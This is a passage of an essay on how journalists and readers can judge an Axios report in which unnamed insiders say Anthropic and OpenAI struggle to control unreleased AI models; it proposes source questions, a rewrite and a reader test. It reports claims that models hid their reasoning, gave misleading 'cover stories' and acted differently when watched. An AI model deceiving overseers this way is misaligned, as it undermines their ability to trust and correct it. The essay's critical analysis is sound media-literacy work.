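The report's most repeated quotation is about possible future models. A researcher told Axios that if companies keep making models smarter, "such that they're actually smarter than us", the models will be able to trick people successfully. Mills also writes that internal models have yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. Raw Story, IBTimes UK and Tom's Hardware all repeated the quotation, and a hurried reader could easily miss that the claim is conditional.

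The number of sources is also easy to misread. More than two dozen people are good evidence of a debate, but they aren't a survey. Some of them work outside the two companies, and nobody knows what share of employees "many" refers to. Twenty-five people would be most of a team of 30 but only 1% of a staff of 2,500.

Companies also leave some models unreleased for reasons other than fear. In August, Anthropic had described a stronger internal system called Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A reporter has to distinguish these from models that a company wanted to sell and then held back.

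The Associated Press's rules for unnamed sources help sort the rest. The news agency accepts material from these sources only if it is information, not opinion or speculation, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. By that standard, "the model gave a false account of its reasoning in a test" is usable. "Executives are out of touch" is an opinion, although it may be newsworthy that several employees hold it. The agency also normally wants more than one independent source, and Axios had many.

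Readers can make a similar check. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* suggests looking at how precisely a journalist describes the sources and whether the article explains why they are unnamed. "Familiar with the internal debates" is fairly vague, since it could describe someone who ran the tests or someone who only heard about them.

Some evidence for the report's main claim comes from a named source. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", or unintended behaviour. His statement supports the unnamed sources but doesn't show how bad the behaviour was, since "various degrees" could include very small ones.

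### Questions for the sources, and a rewrite

A reporter with access to these sources could ask:

- Which model do you mean, and did the company ever plan to release it?
- What did it do that made you doubt anyone could control it?
- How many times did you run that test, and how often did this happen?
- Which safeguards were on, and did the public model behave the same way?
- If the company released it tomorrow, what harm would you expect first, and to whom?
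- What probability would you put on that harm within a year?
- What result would persuade you that the company could release it?
- How do you know how many of your colleagues agree?

The writer should also ask the companies whether the model has crossed a threshold in the current version of their safety framework, and what protects outsiders while staff use the model internally.

Without the answers, a reporter can still write a clearer paragraph:

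> More than two dozen unnamed people who know about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the companies have struggled to control some unreleased AI models in internal tests. They said the most advanced models had left out their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. They also said that many employees doubt the companies can release the models safely, but some believe researchers can fix the problem. The public doesn't yet know how often the tests went wrong, which safeguards were running, what harm a release could cause or how likely that harm is. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe".

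"Safely" breaks the ban, but it has to stay for now because only the sources know what they meant by it, and a more exact word would be the reporter's guess. The sentence about what the public doesn't know is there to discourage readers from guessing too.

The headline could be "Staff doubt Anthropic and OpenAI can control unreleased AI models, sources say". It is barely longer than Axios' headline and keeps the doubt and the attribution.

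### Testing the rewrite on readers

A writer can't easily judge whether her rewrite works, because she already knows what she meant. A newsroom or a university could test the rewrite on several groups, such as the public, officials and security specialists. Within each group, a random half would read the original and the other half would read the rewrite. Nobody should read both, because the first version would affect how they read the second.

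Each reader would then answer three questions without looking back at the article. What harm is the article about? How likely is that harm in the next year, from 0% to 100%? What should the companies or the government do? Readers have to be allowed to answer "The article doesn't say" to any of the three.

For the first question, a simple measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen readers name the same harm. Suppose that 40% of the original's readers name AI escaping control, 30% name hacking by criminals, 20% name job losses and 10% name biological weapons. The chance of a match is

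$$0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$$

If 80% of the rewrite's readers name AI escaping control and two other harms get 10% each, the chance that two readers name the same harm rises to 0.66. The researchers could compare the answers about action in the same way. For the probabilities, they could compare how wide a range the middle half of the answers covers.

More agreement isn't always better. If every reader of the rewrite answered "0%", they would agree completely, but they would all have mistaken an unknown risk for no risk. The paragraph gives no probability, so the best answer to the second question is that the article doesn't say, and the researchers should count how many people choose it. They should also compare the groups, because a rewrite could bring specialists closer together but leave the public, who needed more help, as divided as before.

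A reporter on a deadline can ask five colleagues from other desks to write down their answers separately. If 30% of readers would misunderstand the paragraph in some way, the chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1-0.7^5\approx83\%$$

Five people are too few to measure how common a mistake is, but they will often reveal it.

### What specific wording costs

The rewritten paragraph is about 130 words long, and many readers will see only the headline. The rewrite is also less urgent. If the staff are right that their companies are losing control of powerful systems, a calm list of unknowns could lead readers to put off a problem they should deal with now. Readers may also take "unknown" to mean "unfounded", especially next to a company's confident reply.

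Some sources can't supply the missing details. A description of one unusual test might reveal who ran it, and the Associated Press acknowledges that whistleblowers may lose their jobs if someone traces information back to them. Other details could help attackers. If an editor refused to publish until every question on the checklist had an answer, some true warnings would never reach the public.

People who give up their anonymity can be more specific. Jacob Coxon, for example, named both a harm and a deadline. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, a vague public statement may understate what the speaker believes, and a reporter who asks for details may get a more alarming story.

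A less obvious drawback of making claims specific is that writers will tend to focus on harms somebody has measured. If a company has tested Heron on pump controllers but not on hospital equipment, a careful article will describe the risks to water systems in detail and may not mention hospitals at all. Readers could conclude that hospitals are safe when nobody has checked. A sentence listing the important things nobody has tested would help, though a writer can list only the gaps she has thought of.

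A short warning word is enough when every reader should do the same thing however they interpret it. Someone who sees "Danger" on an electrical cabinet should leave it closed, whatever the voltage. An urgent notice to waterworks could say "Dangerous flaw: disconnect this controller now" and put the details on a linked page. Chalmers suggests asking what difference a doubtful dispute makes. Whether "danger" means a hazard or a risk makes no difference for the electrical cabinet, but the word's meaning matters a great deal for the Axios report, because readers wanted anything from a congressional hearing to a shutdown.

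### What newsroom guidance advises

The Associated Press also publishes the AP Stylebook, a reference for writers and editors, which added a chapter on covering AI in August 2023. *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* (Meir) summarises the chapter's advice that coverage should show how AI tools work, where people use them, how well they perform, who profits and who may suffer. Poynter (2023) reported that the chapter also warns journalists not to repeat claims by a company's staff about how powerful its products are "without providing a check on their assertions", and not to write only about the distant future.

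The authors probably had boasts in mind, but a warning that a model is too powerful to release is also a claim about its power and needs the same check. Garance Burke, who led the work on the chapter, told the Reuters Institute (2023) that AI coverage was in "a hype cycle, or what some might call a doom cycle". For both, she recommended going back to basic questions and consulting people who audit, study or regulate AI systems. The AP Stylebook's *AI* entry on artificial general intelligence tells writers to consider a source's motives. Employees can have motives too, such as a dispute with management, which is one more reason to ask what they saw.

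The Stylebook also advises against attributing human qualities to AI. A reminder about this in September 2026 annoyed a number of people in the industry (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), a Russian article on the dispute, reports that the Stylebook told journalists not to write that models "think", "feel", "want" or "understand". Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that modern systems clearly do think and understand. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objected more modestly that such words can describe behaviour without implying a human mind.

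Shevlin's point seems right, but in a story about risk these words can hide what happened. Under the heading "They know they're being watched", the Axios report describes models that show less of their working and, according to the sources, sometimes write a misleading "cover story". A reader can picture that behaviour, and another laboratory could test for it much more easily than it could test what a model knows.

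None of this advice deals with the word "dangerous", but two newer entries could serve as models for an entry that does. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, reports that under the edition released in May 2026, writers who use "AI agent" should explain what the system is for, and should use "vibe coding", slang for writing software with AI tools, only in quotations. An entry for "dangerous" could combine these rules. Writers would use the word only when quoting someone, and would then explain what harm the speaker means and how likely the speaker thinks it is, or report that the speaker didn't say.
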